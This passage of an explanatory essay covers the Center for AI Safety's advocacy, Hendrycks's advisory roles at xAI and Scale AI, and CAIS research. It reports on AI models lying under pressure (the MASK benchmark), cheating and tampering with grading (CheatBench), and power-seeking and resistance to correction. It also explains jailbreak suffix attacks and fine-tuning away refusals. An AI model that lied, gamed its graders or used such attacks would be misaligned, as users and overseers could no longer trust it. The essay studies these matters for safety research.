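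New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had given up audits, along with other heavier duties. SB 1047 would have required them two years earlier than the Illinois law does.

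These laws also drew election spending for and against the legislators who wrote them. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future, a political fund financed by AI investors and executives, spent $8.2 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, and Bores lost. Public First, a pro-safety group with backing from Anthropic, gave another $3 million to a fund supporting Wiener's run for Congress. Each sum is more than the Action Fund spent in all of 2024.

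The Action Fund had a much smaller part in SB 53 than in SB 1047. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security Action California sponsored both bills, but a newer group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Action Fund as the third sponsor. Calvin had by then left the Action Fund for Encode and continued the work there. The Action Fund's clearest contribution to the later laws was SB 1047, which failed but gave other states a draft to work from and showed them which clauses the industry would fight hardest.

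## What did advising AI companies involve, and did it compromise the centre?

While the Action Fund lobbied for rules on AI companies, its president, Hendrycks, was advising some of them. He became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2023, six weeks after CAIS published the extinction statement. In November 2024 he also began advising Scale AI, which supplies training data. He took almost no money from either company. If these roles compromised CAIS, they did so by affecting what Hendrycks, its director, said in public, or by giving a company a reputation for safety that it hadn't earned.

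### A dollar a year

Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023 to compete with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that Hendrycks would advise the company, according to its website.

According to Time, the appointment began with a warning published that spring in the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, that another AI developer would increase competition and leave everyone less time for safety. The warning was a response to rumours of Musk's plans. Hendrycks emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and the exchange led to a series of interviews. Hendrycks said he met Musk only towards the end of them.

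Hendrycks repeated the warning after joining xAI, telling Time that competitive pressure was still the largest risk factor. He said that when he raised it at their first meeting, Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". He expected Musk's wealth to make xAI one of the top AI companies in any case, and he preferred to be there advising on how to make its systems as safe as possible. He left the problem of competition to governments and international institutions. He called the companies "potentially a bit of a distraction" from a future arms race between militaries, which he gave an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity.

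Hendrycks was right that xAI would go ahead without him, but it is much less clear that an adviser could change what it did. He had no power to delay a release, so his influence depended on whether Musk and his staff chose to listen. Musk's assurance about competition, at least, meant little. Two years later, xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities", which is hard to do without taking part in the race.

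xAI paid Hendrycks $1 a year and gave him no shares. He arranged this to avoid conflicts of interest, and the terms were the same in April 2025, when SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference profile, noted that he held the post "independently". The organisers still billed him as "AI Safety Advisor, xAI" and mentioned CAIS only in the text below.

Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models, paid Hendrycks $12 a year as an advisor, or "12x my xAI role", as he told Goldman (2024) in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. He again had no shares. Investors valued the company at about $14 billion when he joined. He explained that he and Scale had spent the past year working together on research and on tests of models' safety and capabilities. A copy of his personal website on Longterm Wiki lists xAI and Scale AI as the companies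 he advised.

Scale may have wanted more than technical advice. Goldman noted that Hendrycks had connections throughout the AI industry and was close to Musk, whom Donald Trump had just chosen to run a new government department. Hiring him might therefore strengthen the company's ties to the incoming administration. This is a journalist's guess about Scale's motives, but a company can benefit from an adviser's name and contacts even if the adviser gets nothing in return, so Hendrycks's token salary does not fully settle whether the work compromised the centre.

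### An objection from the centre's own side

In July 2023, within days of xAI's launch, a critic on LessWrong objected to the appointment. The critic shared Hendrycks's fears about AI and thought the extinction statement had been a success. But the critic argued that CAIS's name, and its role in organising the most widely reported statement on the subject, had made it one of the field's most visible public representatives, so it ought to be fairly neutral and free of obvious conflicts of interest. This mattered particularly in 2023, when opponents were already saying that talk of extinction served the leading AI companies. Even if advising one of them had no effect on the CAIS director's judgement, the critic argued, politicians and the public would be sensible to suspect that it did.

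The critic also worried that a well-known adviser might provide cover for a company whose safety plans were weak. xAI's plan in 2023 was thin. According to VentureBeat, Musk's main idea was that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Such a system would supposedly keep humanity alive because a universe with people is more interesting than one without. Readers on LessWrong replied that a curious machine might find other arrangements of matter more interesting, or might modify people to see what happened. The critic asked whether Hendrycks had advised xAI on this plan too.

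The appointment seems to have made xAI look safer to some people. In the same discussion, one reader described xAI as safety-conscious, and when another asked why, a third answered that having Hendrycks as an adviser counted for something. Millwood, in *Ben Millwood's Shortform*, also reported that some of the optimism about xAI's attitude to safety came from its choice of Hendrycks, though Millwood wasn't convinced. In *AISN #14*, an issue of its newsletter, CAIS acknowledged that xAI might increase competitive pressure, but counted Musk's long-standing concern about AI and the listing of Hendrycks as an adviser in the company's favour. The newsletter disclosed Hendrycks's $1 salary and lack of a financial stake. xAI had not yet released a model or published a safety policy when its supporters gave it credit for the appointment.

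Hendrycks replied on LessWrong, "No good deed goes unpunished. By default there would likely be no advising." The second sentence is a reasonable defence of giving xAI advice, but it doesn't explain why the director of CAIS had to give it or why xAI had to announce it. The critic asked whether he had considered advising the company privately or finding it another adviser.

Other readers defended him on different grounds. Some pointed out that "center" is an ordinary word for an institute, as in Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. One thought the extinction statement had made it easier for other groups to influence policy, so CAIS had added to the field's credibility as well as drawing on it. Another saw a possible advantage in the publicity, because an adviser whose name is on the website can embarrass the company by leaving. That gives him some leverage if the company believes he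 would leave.

### The stake in Gray Swan AI

In the summer of 2024, while California's legislators were considering SB 1047, opponents drew attention to Hendrycks's investment in Gray Swan AI, which develops tools for auditing the risks of AI models. Hendrycks had played a large part in drafting the bill, and developers that had to meet the bill's testing and audit rules might have become Gray Swan's customers. Goldman later recounted that critics called this a conflict of interest.

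They were right that Hendrycks had a financial incentive, even if it wasn't his motive. The bill named no supplier and would have applied to only a few very large companies. Hendrycks had also argued for more testing of AI models in 2021, long before he could have expected to profit from this bill. But a conflict of interest exists whether or not someone acts on it. Legislators deciding whether to require audits were entitled to know that one of the bill's chief advocates owned part of a company in the auditing business.

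Hendrycks responded by announcing on X that he would divest from Gray Swan and continue as an unpaid adviser. His stake was reportedly worth about $20 million. This is good evidence that he was sincere, since someone who wanted the bill to enrich himself would be unlikely to give up the shares and keep campaigning for it. Divesting before anyone complained would have spared the campaign some trouble.

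Hendrycks was advising xAI while sponsoring SB 1047, a bill to restrain the company. That counts against the idea that the post had made him lenient towards the industry, but it would be stronger evidence if Musk had opposed the bill. Because Musk supported it, Hendrycks never had to choose publicly between the company and the bill.

### What xAI took from the centre's research

A company's written policy can be compared with its adviser's own work, whereas their private conversations leave little trace. On 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft Risk Management Framework explaining how it would measure and limit the dangers of its Grok models. The draft named several benchmarks and gave an example limit for each.

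Hendrycks had co-written several of these tests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work with viruses. MASK measures honesty by asking a model a question neutrally and then again under pressure to lie. xAI referred to the MASK study by a working title, *Beyond Truthfulness*, a month before it came out, so the company had probably heard about it from Hendrycks or his colleagues.

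The draft also proposed tests of a model's preferences. Researchers can ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and work out from its choices how highly it values each outcome, called its utility. They then measure how these utilities correlate with the amount of power each outcome would give the AI. xAI suggested requiring a correlation below 0 for coercive power, meaning that the model would tend to prefer outcomes that gave it less of that power. Other limits concerned non-coercive power, the spread of AI systems similar to the model, and the model's willingness to let people change its values. These ideas came from *Utility Engineering*, another study that Hendrycks co-wrote.

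xAI promised an updated version within three months. It took six, and the framework that xAI (2025) adopted on 20 August kept most of the benchmarks but few of the limits:

| Test | Example limit in the February draft | August framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP, biology | 65% correct (GPT-4 scored 82.2%) | Listed, no limit |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% correct (GPT-4 scored 55.3%) | Listed, no limit |
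| VCT | 15% correct (expert virologists scored 22.1%) | Listed, no limit |
| BioLP-bench: find the mistake in a biology protocol | 20% correct (experts scored 38.4%) | Listed, no limit |
| LAB-Bench: repair a biology protocol | 50% correct (experts scored 79%) | Dropped |
| Cybench: hacking challenges | 30% solved (the leading model solved 35%) | Listed, no limit |
| MASK | Lies in under 50% of tests | Lies in under 50% of tests |
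| Utility functions | Four limits | Dropped |
| Restricted biology and chemistry queries | None | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 |

The February limits for dangerous knowledge were demanding. GPT-4, then nearly two years old, scored 17 percentage points above the example limit on the biology questions. The draft used the limits to test whether Grok's safeguards were adequate, so Grok could presumably have passed by refusing to answer or by having the knowledge removed. Even in February the numbers were only examples, and xAI reserved the right to release a model that exceeded one if the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks.

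xAI weakened some of the wording as well. In February it wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In August it wrote that it "may". The draft listed power-seeking and resistance to correction among the traits that could make an AI hard to control. The August framework concentrated on deception and sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear) and called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative".

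Other parts became more concrete. xAI worked with biosecurity specialists to identify five stages in making a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should give no substantial help, such as getting around controls on laboratory supplies. It added filters that detect these topics in conversations and block the answer. The limit of 1 in 20 applied to a set of restricted questions xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

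That limit is looser than it sounds if a user can keep trying. Suppose Grok answers 4% of restricted queries, which meets the criterion, and that each rewording of a question is an independent attempt. The chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that blocks one version of a question will probably block similar ones, and xAI could suspend a suspicious account. But an average refusal rate is a poor measure of what a patient attacker can get.

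The limit for MASK is weaker still, since a model that lies in 49% of the tests passes. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay published in the newsletter AI Lab Watch about two weeks after the framework, concluded that the policy would reduce risk very little and that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A longer version on LessWrong, with the same title, describes a test in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo whose job is to attract tourists. A model that misleads people about the zoo is dishonest, but it may only be playing the part it was given, and its answer doesn't show whether it would resist being switched off. The longer version also pointed out that xAI hadn't said whether Grok met the limit of 1 in 20.

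Hendrycks therefore seems to have influenced the framework, but only superficially. xAI used his tests but dropped the part of the draft that dealt most directly with his main concern, whether AI systems might come to seek power. His supporters could reply that xAI might have published something even weaker without him, which nobody can check. They could also say that no company had a reliable test for a future takeover. That is true, but it was a reason to be cautious about releasing models, and xAI instead set a limit that a model could meet while lying almost half the time.

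### Vouching for Grok 4

xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025, while the final framework was still overdue, and it did so without a safety report. Other leading companies usually published one, though not always promptly. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their releases. He added, in a post quoted by TechCrunch, that they at least made some effort to check a model's safety before release and to record what they found. "xAI does not," he wrote. Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could see that there was no report.

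Hendrycks publicly disputed the claim that xAI had done no safety testing. He said the company had run "dangerous capability evals" (tests of whether a model can help with things like weapons or hacking), but he gave no results, according to Fortune (2025). He may well have been right, and he may not have been free to release the company's data, but outsiders had only his word for it. A year earlier he had campaigned for SB 1047, which was meant to spare the public from having to trust a company's assurances, such as the one he was now giving.

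This is the clearest case of the xAI post hampering CAIS. An independent safety organisation could have joined Marks in asking for the results, or at least said that a major release without a report was unacceptable, but Hendrycks's position made it awkward for him to do either. His denial doesn't show that he put xAI's interests ahead of safety, and he may have pressed for publication in private. But in public he defended the company on the facts when the more important complaint was about secrecy, much as the critic on LessWrong had feared two years before.

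xAI published the Grok 4 model card on 20 August, the same day as the framework and about six weeks after the release. It has published more since then. xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 31 December with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which still used WMDP. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covered malicious use and loss of control, with separate assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation.

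This improvement probably owes more to the law than to the adviser. The December framework appeared the day before California's SB 53 made such documents compulsory for large developers. In June 2026 xAI (2026) revised its policy again and followed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The subjects in the April system card match the four main risks in that code. xAI's most regular disclosures came after two and a half years of voluntary advice, when governments had begun to require them. That fits the hope Hendrycks expressed to Time in 2023 that governments would deal with the pressures he couldn't remove as an adviser.

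### Leaving on the day of the DealBook Summit

On 18 November 2026, Hendrycks joined a panel on advanced AI at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit. The moderator, Michael Barbaro, said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

Hendrycks told the audience that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had spent years blocking them. "So now it's, we're going to need a more blunt intervention," he said, and he proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. An adviser who wants those runs to stop would find it difficult to keep helping a company that conducts them. The companies' opposition to narrow rules helps explain his change of policy, but it doesn't by itself explain why he left xAI, or why he left that morning. The industry had fought SB 1047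 in 2024, and Musk had been one of the few company heads to support it.

The timing of Hendrycks's departure from xAI may have a simpler explanation. On the same day, CAIS announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacks the safety record of Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. If Hendrycks had still been advising xAI, Anthropic could have dismissed the criticism as coming from a rival's adviser. His departure weakened that reply, but Anthropic could still point out that he had advised xAI for more than three years and left only hours earlier. The statement's signatories also include Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023 and who now runs another AI company.

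## Did the technical research stop?

CAIS kept publishing technical research throughout its public campaign, though much less of it in 2026. On 23 November 2026, the list of papers on its website, *CAIS AI Safety Research*, had 47 entries. Hendrycks co-wrote the 14 that date from 2021 or earlier, before the organisation existed. The other 33 came out between 2022 and 2026.

### Thirty-three papers

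In the table below, each of the 33 counts once, under whatever it mainly measures or tries to change:

- Robustness and monitoring: whether a model behaves as intended under attack or on unusual inputs, and whether people can tell what is happening inside it.
- Dangerous capabilities: whether a model has knowledge or skills that would help someone cause mass harm.
- Honesty and values: whether a model lies or cheats, what it prefers, and how it handles moral questions.
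- General capability: how well a model does ordinary intellectual work.
- Policy and argument: papers that measure nothing new and argue about risk, strategy or ethics.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 23 Nov) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness and monitoring | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Honesty and values | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
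| General capability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Policy and argument | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All papers | 3 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 33 |

A few of these placements are debatable. *AgentHarm*, which tests whether AI agents carry out malicious requests, is under robustness but could go under dangerous capabilities. CAIS files *A Definition of AGI* with its conceptual work, but it is under general capability here because it proposes a way to score that. *Safetywashing*, the only paper in the "Other" row, tests benchmarks rather than models. CAIS also dates *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* to 2023, a year after Hendrycks and Mazeika released it.

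CAIS labels each of its papers technical or conceptual. By those labels, it published two technical papers in 2022, six in 2023, six in 2024, eight in 2025 and three in 2026. The number did not fall in 2024, when the Action Fund was fighting for SB 1047, which suggests that campaigning did not displace research. All six papers from that year are technical, and none is about policy.

The fall from eight to three in 2026 is the only sign of decline in these figures, and the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The list is also selective. It leaves out MMLU, Hendrycks's best-known benchmark, and *DecodingTrust*, a study of GPT models that won a prize at NeurIPS in 2023. It includes some papers led by people outside the center, and it counts a philosophical essay by one person the same as a benchmark made by dozens.

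### Money and computers

Spending would be a better measure than a list of paper titles, but the available figures don't separate research from advocacy. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* puts total expenses for 2022 at $816,760, with five employees. The main activities that year were a workshop at NeurIPS, a contest to detect hidden triggers in models, and a fellowship for philosophers. For 2023, Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists two programmes: $2.8 million for a computer cluster that CAIS lends to researchers, and $1.2 million for courses, workshops and other field-building. It gives no separate figure for CAIS's own papers or for publicising the extinction statement.

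Even with a complete set of accounts, some work would be hard to classify as research or advocacy. In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) counted its help in starting a $20 million National Science Foundation fund as advocacy, although the fund pays for research on AI safety. In tax data republished by Siviq, the Action Fund names "AI safety and policy research" among its main programmes. Still, CAIS spent more on the computing cluster in 2023 than the Action Fund's total 2024 spending of about $2.4 million.

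CAIS opened its computing cluster in February 2023 because academics often can't afford to run large models. The cluster has 256 Nvidia A100 chips and a support team, and approved researchers use it for free. It is much too small to train a frontier model. If each chip performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the cluster would need about 99 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 1047 would have applied.

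By November 2023 about 200 people had used the cluster and produced 32 papers. A year later the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from 2024. In a user survey, 70% of the laboratories that replied said they could not have done their project at the same scale without the cluster. People who receive free computing have reason to answer such surveys favorably, but most universities had nothing comparable.

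The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) refers applicants for its compute cluster to its 2021 agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, for suitable topics, so the agenda still influences who gets computing time. Some of the work done on the cluster is ordinary computer security, such as detecting malware on Android phones. One group built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they already held a grant for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Outsiders therefore lost some access before the number of papers fell.

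### Which safety tests measure safety?

Hendrycks argued in 2022 that research should count as safety work only if it improves safety beyond what rising capability brings by itself. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues turned that idea into a measurement in *Safetywashing*, published on 31 July 2024, two weeks before the main amendments to SB 1047. The title, a play on greenwashing, refers to companies presenting more capable models as safety advances.

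The study first needed a single number for how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues collected the scores of dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and tests of mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Then they used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model:

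C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_b z_b

Here C is a model's capabilities score, z₁ to z_b are its standardised scores on b benchmarks, and the squares of the weights w add up to one. Models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others, so this one sum captures most of the differences between them.

The last step is to rank the models by C, rank them again by a safety benchmark, and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation does this. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models without ties,

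ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one reverses the other. Here is the whole procedure with four invented models and only two capability benchmarks, in which case the two weights are equal:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Safety test A | Safety test B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | −1.70 | 45 | 60 |
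| 2 | 50 | 30 | −0.32 | 55 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | −0.06 | 52 | 40 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 2.08 | 80 | 55 |

Safety test A has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and test B has −0.6. A company could raise its score on test A just by building a stronger model, which it would do anyway, but a better score on test B would need separate work.

Like test A, many real safety benchmarks turned out to track capability. They included TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and tests of how well a chatbot's answers please people. The Brier score also tracked capability, as Hendrycks had warned in 2022, and so did ETHICS, his own dataset of moral judgements. Tests of social bias, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) tracked capability much less.

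A property can be important even if its benchmark correlates highly with capability. It is better for a model to understand moral rules than not to, even if every large model learns them anyway. The finding helps decide where a small field should put its effort. A low correlation proves little, since a test with random scores would also have one. Companies often put more safety training into their largest models, so some of the correlation could come from that training rather than from capability. The method is useful for catching bad safety benchmarks, but researchers still have to argue that a particular benchmark is a good one.

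### Measuring weapons knowledge, and removing it

CAIS's main work on dangerous capabilities, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), came out in March 2024. It measures a model's knowledge of weapons and hacking indirectly, because a public test that asked for dangerous information would also reveal it. Its multiple-choice questions cover related knowledge that a person would need before reaching the dangerous part, and exclude anything whose answer was itself too sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions, and by the end of the year CAIS gave the number as 3,668. Each question has four options, as in MMLU.

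Companies usually deal with such knowledge by training a model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who can download the model can train the refusals away. Researchers using the CAIS cluster did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, and the model then refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

Li and colleagues tried to remove the knowledge itself, which researchers call unlearning. As a language model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and later stages of the model work from these. The method retrains the model on two collections of text at once. On hazardous material, it pushes the activations towards a meaningless random direction, so that later stages have nothing to work with. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to what they were. In symbols, training makes this sum as small as possible:

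‖h(hazardous text) − r‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here h and h₀ are the activations of the retrained and original models, r is the random direction, and α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary ability. The retrained models' scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell close to the level expected from guessing, while their MMLU scores hardly changed.

The average understates how much worse the retrained models got at legitimate subjects close to the hazardous ones, such as virology, which a vaccine researcher might want help with. The benchmark is also limited, because recognising the right answer out of four is much easier than making anything in a laboratory. CAIS's second benchmark in this area, the Virology Capabilities Test, was closer to practical laboratory work.

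Unlearning is also reversible, because someone with the model's weights can teach it the material again. In August 2024 CAIS and others published a way of training open models to resist this, and CAIS wrote that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after fine-tuning". That is a bold claim, because attackers can keep trying after the paper is published. But if such a safeguard held, companies could release open models with much less risk, and the fight over open models badly damaged SB 1047.

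### Telling a lie from a mistake

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced an honesty test that distinguishes a model's lies from its mistakes. Tests such as TruthfulQA don't make this distinction, which is one reason their scores rise with capability. xAI later put the MASK test in its risk framework.

Suppose a prompt tells a model that it works for a Sydney tour company, which sells more tickets when visitors think Sydney is the capital of Australia. A customer asks which city is the capital. The researchers record the answer, then put the same question neutrally and in several different ways. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. There are four possible results:

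| Neutral answer | Answer to the customer | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |

The third model is ignorant but honest. The fourth counts as dishonest because it contradicts its own belief, even though what it tells the customer happens to be true.

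MASK has more than 1,500 human-written examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a way of making models more honest, describes six kinds of pressure. Some prompts invite the model to misstate a well-known fact or invent statistics. Others give it private information and encourage it to tell the user something else, so the researchers don't need to ask about its beliefs. In another kind, the model has already told a falsehood and can either admit it or stand by it.

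Ren and colleagues reported that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and that leading models that did well on truthfulness tests often lied when pressed. Honesty is therefore a good subject for safety research by the standard of *Safetywashing*, because companies won't make models more honest just by making them larger. Ren and colleagues also improved honesty somewhat by adjusting a model's activations while it ran, a technique that CAIS researchers had helped develop in 2023.

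Some of the behaviour in MASK is lying only in a broad sense. In one category a user supplies a draft containing falsehoods and asks the model to continue it, and in another the user asks for disinformation. The user isn't deceived in either case, though later readers may be. A model that complies helps a person deceive others, which is a real harm but weak evidence of whether the model would deceive its own operators. People who cite MASK as evidence about rogue AI need results from the narrower categories, in which the model misleads the person it is talking to.

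### A hard exam and a set of freelance jobs

In 2025 CAIS also published three benchmarks of general capability, all made with Scale AI, the data company that Hendrycks was advising. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions to which more than 1,200 people had contributed by the end of 2024. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which guaranteed low scores at first. The best models got fewer than 10% right in January 2025. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, without tools, in November 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

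An exam doesn't show whether anyone would pay for a model's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 completed, paid freelance projects in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the finished work. Half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human evaluators then compare that version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

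The best agent passed 2.5% of the time in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported a new best of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of all remote jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require conversation with the client, and most jobs involve a good deal of that. The pass-or-fail scoring can also exaggerate how sudden the change was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole project only 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% of the time. At 92% per part, it succeeds 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43% of the time. A moderate improvement in reliability is therefore enough to make an agent a competitor to freelancers, who are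 hired to deliver finished projects.

### Do capability benchmarks speed up the race?

CAIS warns that companies are racing to build dangerously capable systems, but it also supplies some of the benchmarks they compete on. A well-known benchmark gives engineers a target and companies a score to advertise. Companies quoted MMLU scores in their announcements for years, and then scores on Humanity's Last Exam. In 2022 Hendrycks recommended that safety researchers use measurable goals to make faster progress. If he was right, measurable goals should speed up capabilities work too. Scale AI, the partner in all three benchmarks, earns its money by selling training data to companies that want higher scores.

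At the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave its reason for building the exam. It said models were passing undergraduate-level tests and starting to become useful as agents, and that tracking them past that point was vital for effective oversight. Governments can't respond to an ability that nobody outside the companies has measured. Building a test is also allowed under CAIS's rule for its own research, at least as written. The rule excludes safety gains that come from making models more capable in general, and a test doesn't make a model more capable. CAIS openly labels all three tests as capability benchmarks, so it can't fairly be accused of safetywashing.

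The defence works better for the Remote Labor Index than for Humanity's Last Exam. Companies that sell AI agents already had strong commercial reasons to want them to complete paid work, so the index probably added little to their motivation, and it gave legislators and workers a figure they can understand without knowing machine learning. By contrast, there was hardly any commercial demand for answers to obscure academic questions until a famous test rewarded them, and a percentage on such a test gives a minister very little to act on. Nobody has measured how much either benchmark accelerated the companies, and the effect may be small compared with that of their spending on computing. But when Hendrycks and TW123 asked other researchers to avoid speeding up AI, they did not demand proof that the effect would be large.

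### From damaged photographs to deception and jobs

The subject of the research has changed more than the amount. Of the 13 technical papers that CAIS lists from before 2022, 11 are about robustness or anomaly detection, and most of those use image data. CAIS has not labelled any paper "anomaly detection" since then. The "robustness" label lasted longer, going to four papers in 2023, three in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026.

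Part of the explanation is that the technology changed. Image classifiers were the obvious thing to study in 2019, and chatbots were in 2023. The older skills carried over quite directly. In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd-looking text that make a chatbot answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. These strings are adversarial examples made of words instead of pixels. The researchers computed them using models whose internals they could access, and the same strings often worked on models whose internals they couldn't. According to the Center for AI Safety, the attack bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2.

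The defensive work continued too, with two projects that resemble research on image classifiers from 2019. *HarmBench*, from February 2024, gives researchers a standard way to compare attacks and defences, and the American and British AI safety institutes used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Later that year CAIS helped develop "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model's internal processing when the model begins to produce something dangerous. In a contest with cash prizes, it took 20,000 attempts to jailbreak a model trained this way.

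CAIS chose weapons as the main use of its work on unlearning. The technology does not explain that choice, since researchers can use the same method to remove private data or copyrighted text from a model. The subjects of WMDP match almost exactly the weapons and cyberattacks that the Action Fund's bill listed as critical harms. The research and the lobbying clearly had the same priorities here, and WMDP gave legislators and companies a way to measure the danger, which the bill did not provide.

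The 2026 papers are less clearly related to catastrophic risk. One aims to reduce political bias that appears only when someone compares a model's answers to different questions. Another measures what it calls functional wellbeing, or how consistently models behave as though some experiences are good or bad for them, without claiming that the models are conscious. The third, *CheatBench*, from September, gives AI agents difficult assignments and opportunities to cheat, such as hidden answers or a way to tamper with the grading, and examines their actions to measure how many cheat. It tests for reward hacking, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016.

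## Why did the centre break with the AI companies in 2026?

In March 2025 Hendrycks dismissed a moratorium on AI as unworkable, in a strategy he wrote with the head of a company he advised. But on 18 November 2026, while CAIS was still publishing benchmarks, he asked governments for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs and signed a public attack on Anthropic.

### Deterrence by sabotage

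Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They wrote it for people concerned with national security and defined superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They were especially worried about a country handing AI research over to AI systems, which could fit ten years of progress into one. The leading country might gain an unbeatable military advantage or lose control of the AI it had built, and its rivals would have reason to fear both.

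The three authors expected those rivals to respond with sabotage. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects others to wreck its bid for dominance has less reason to make one. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage it, for instance by corrupting a training run.
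3. Hackers openly attack its data centres or their power supply.
4. Armed forces bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the great powers were already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and damage. They wanted governments to make the standoff safer by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, and allowing inspections. They also wanted governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and make more chips at home.

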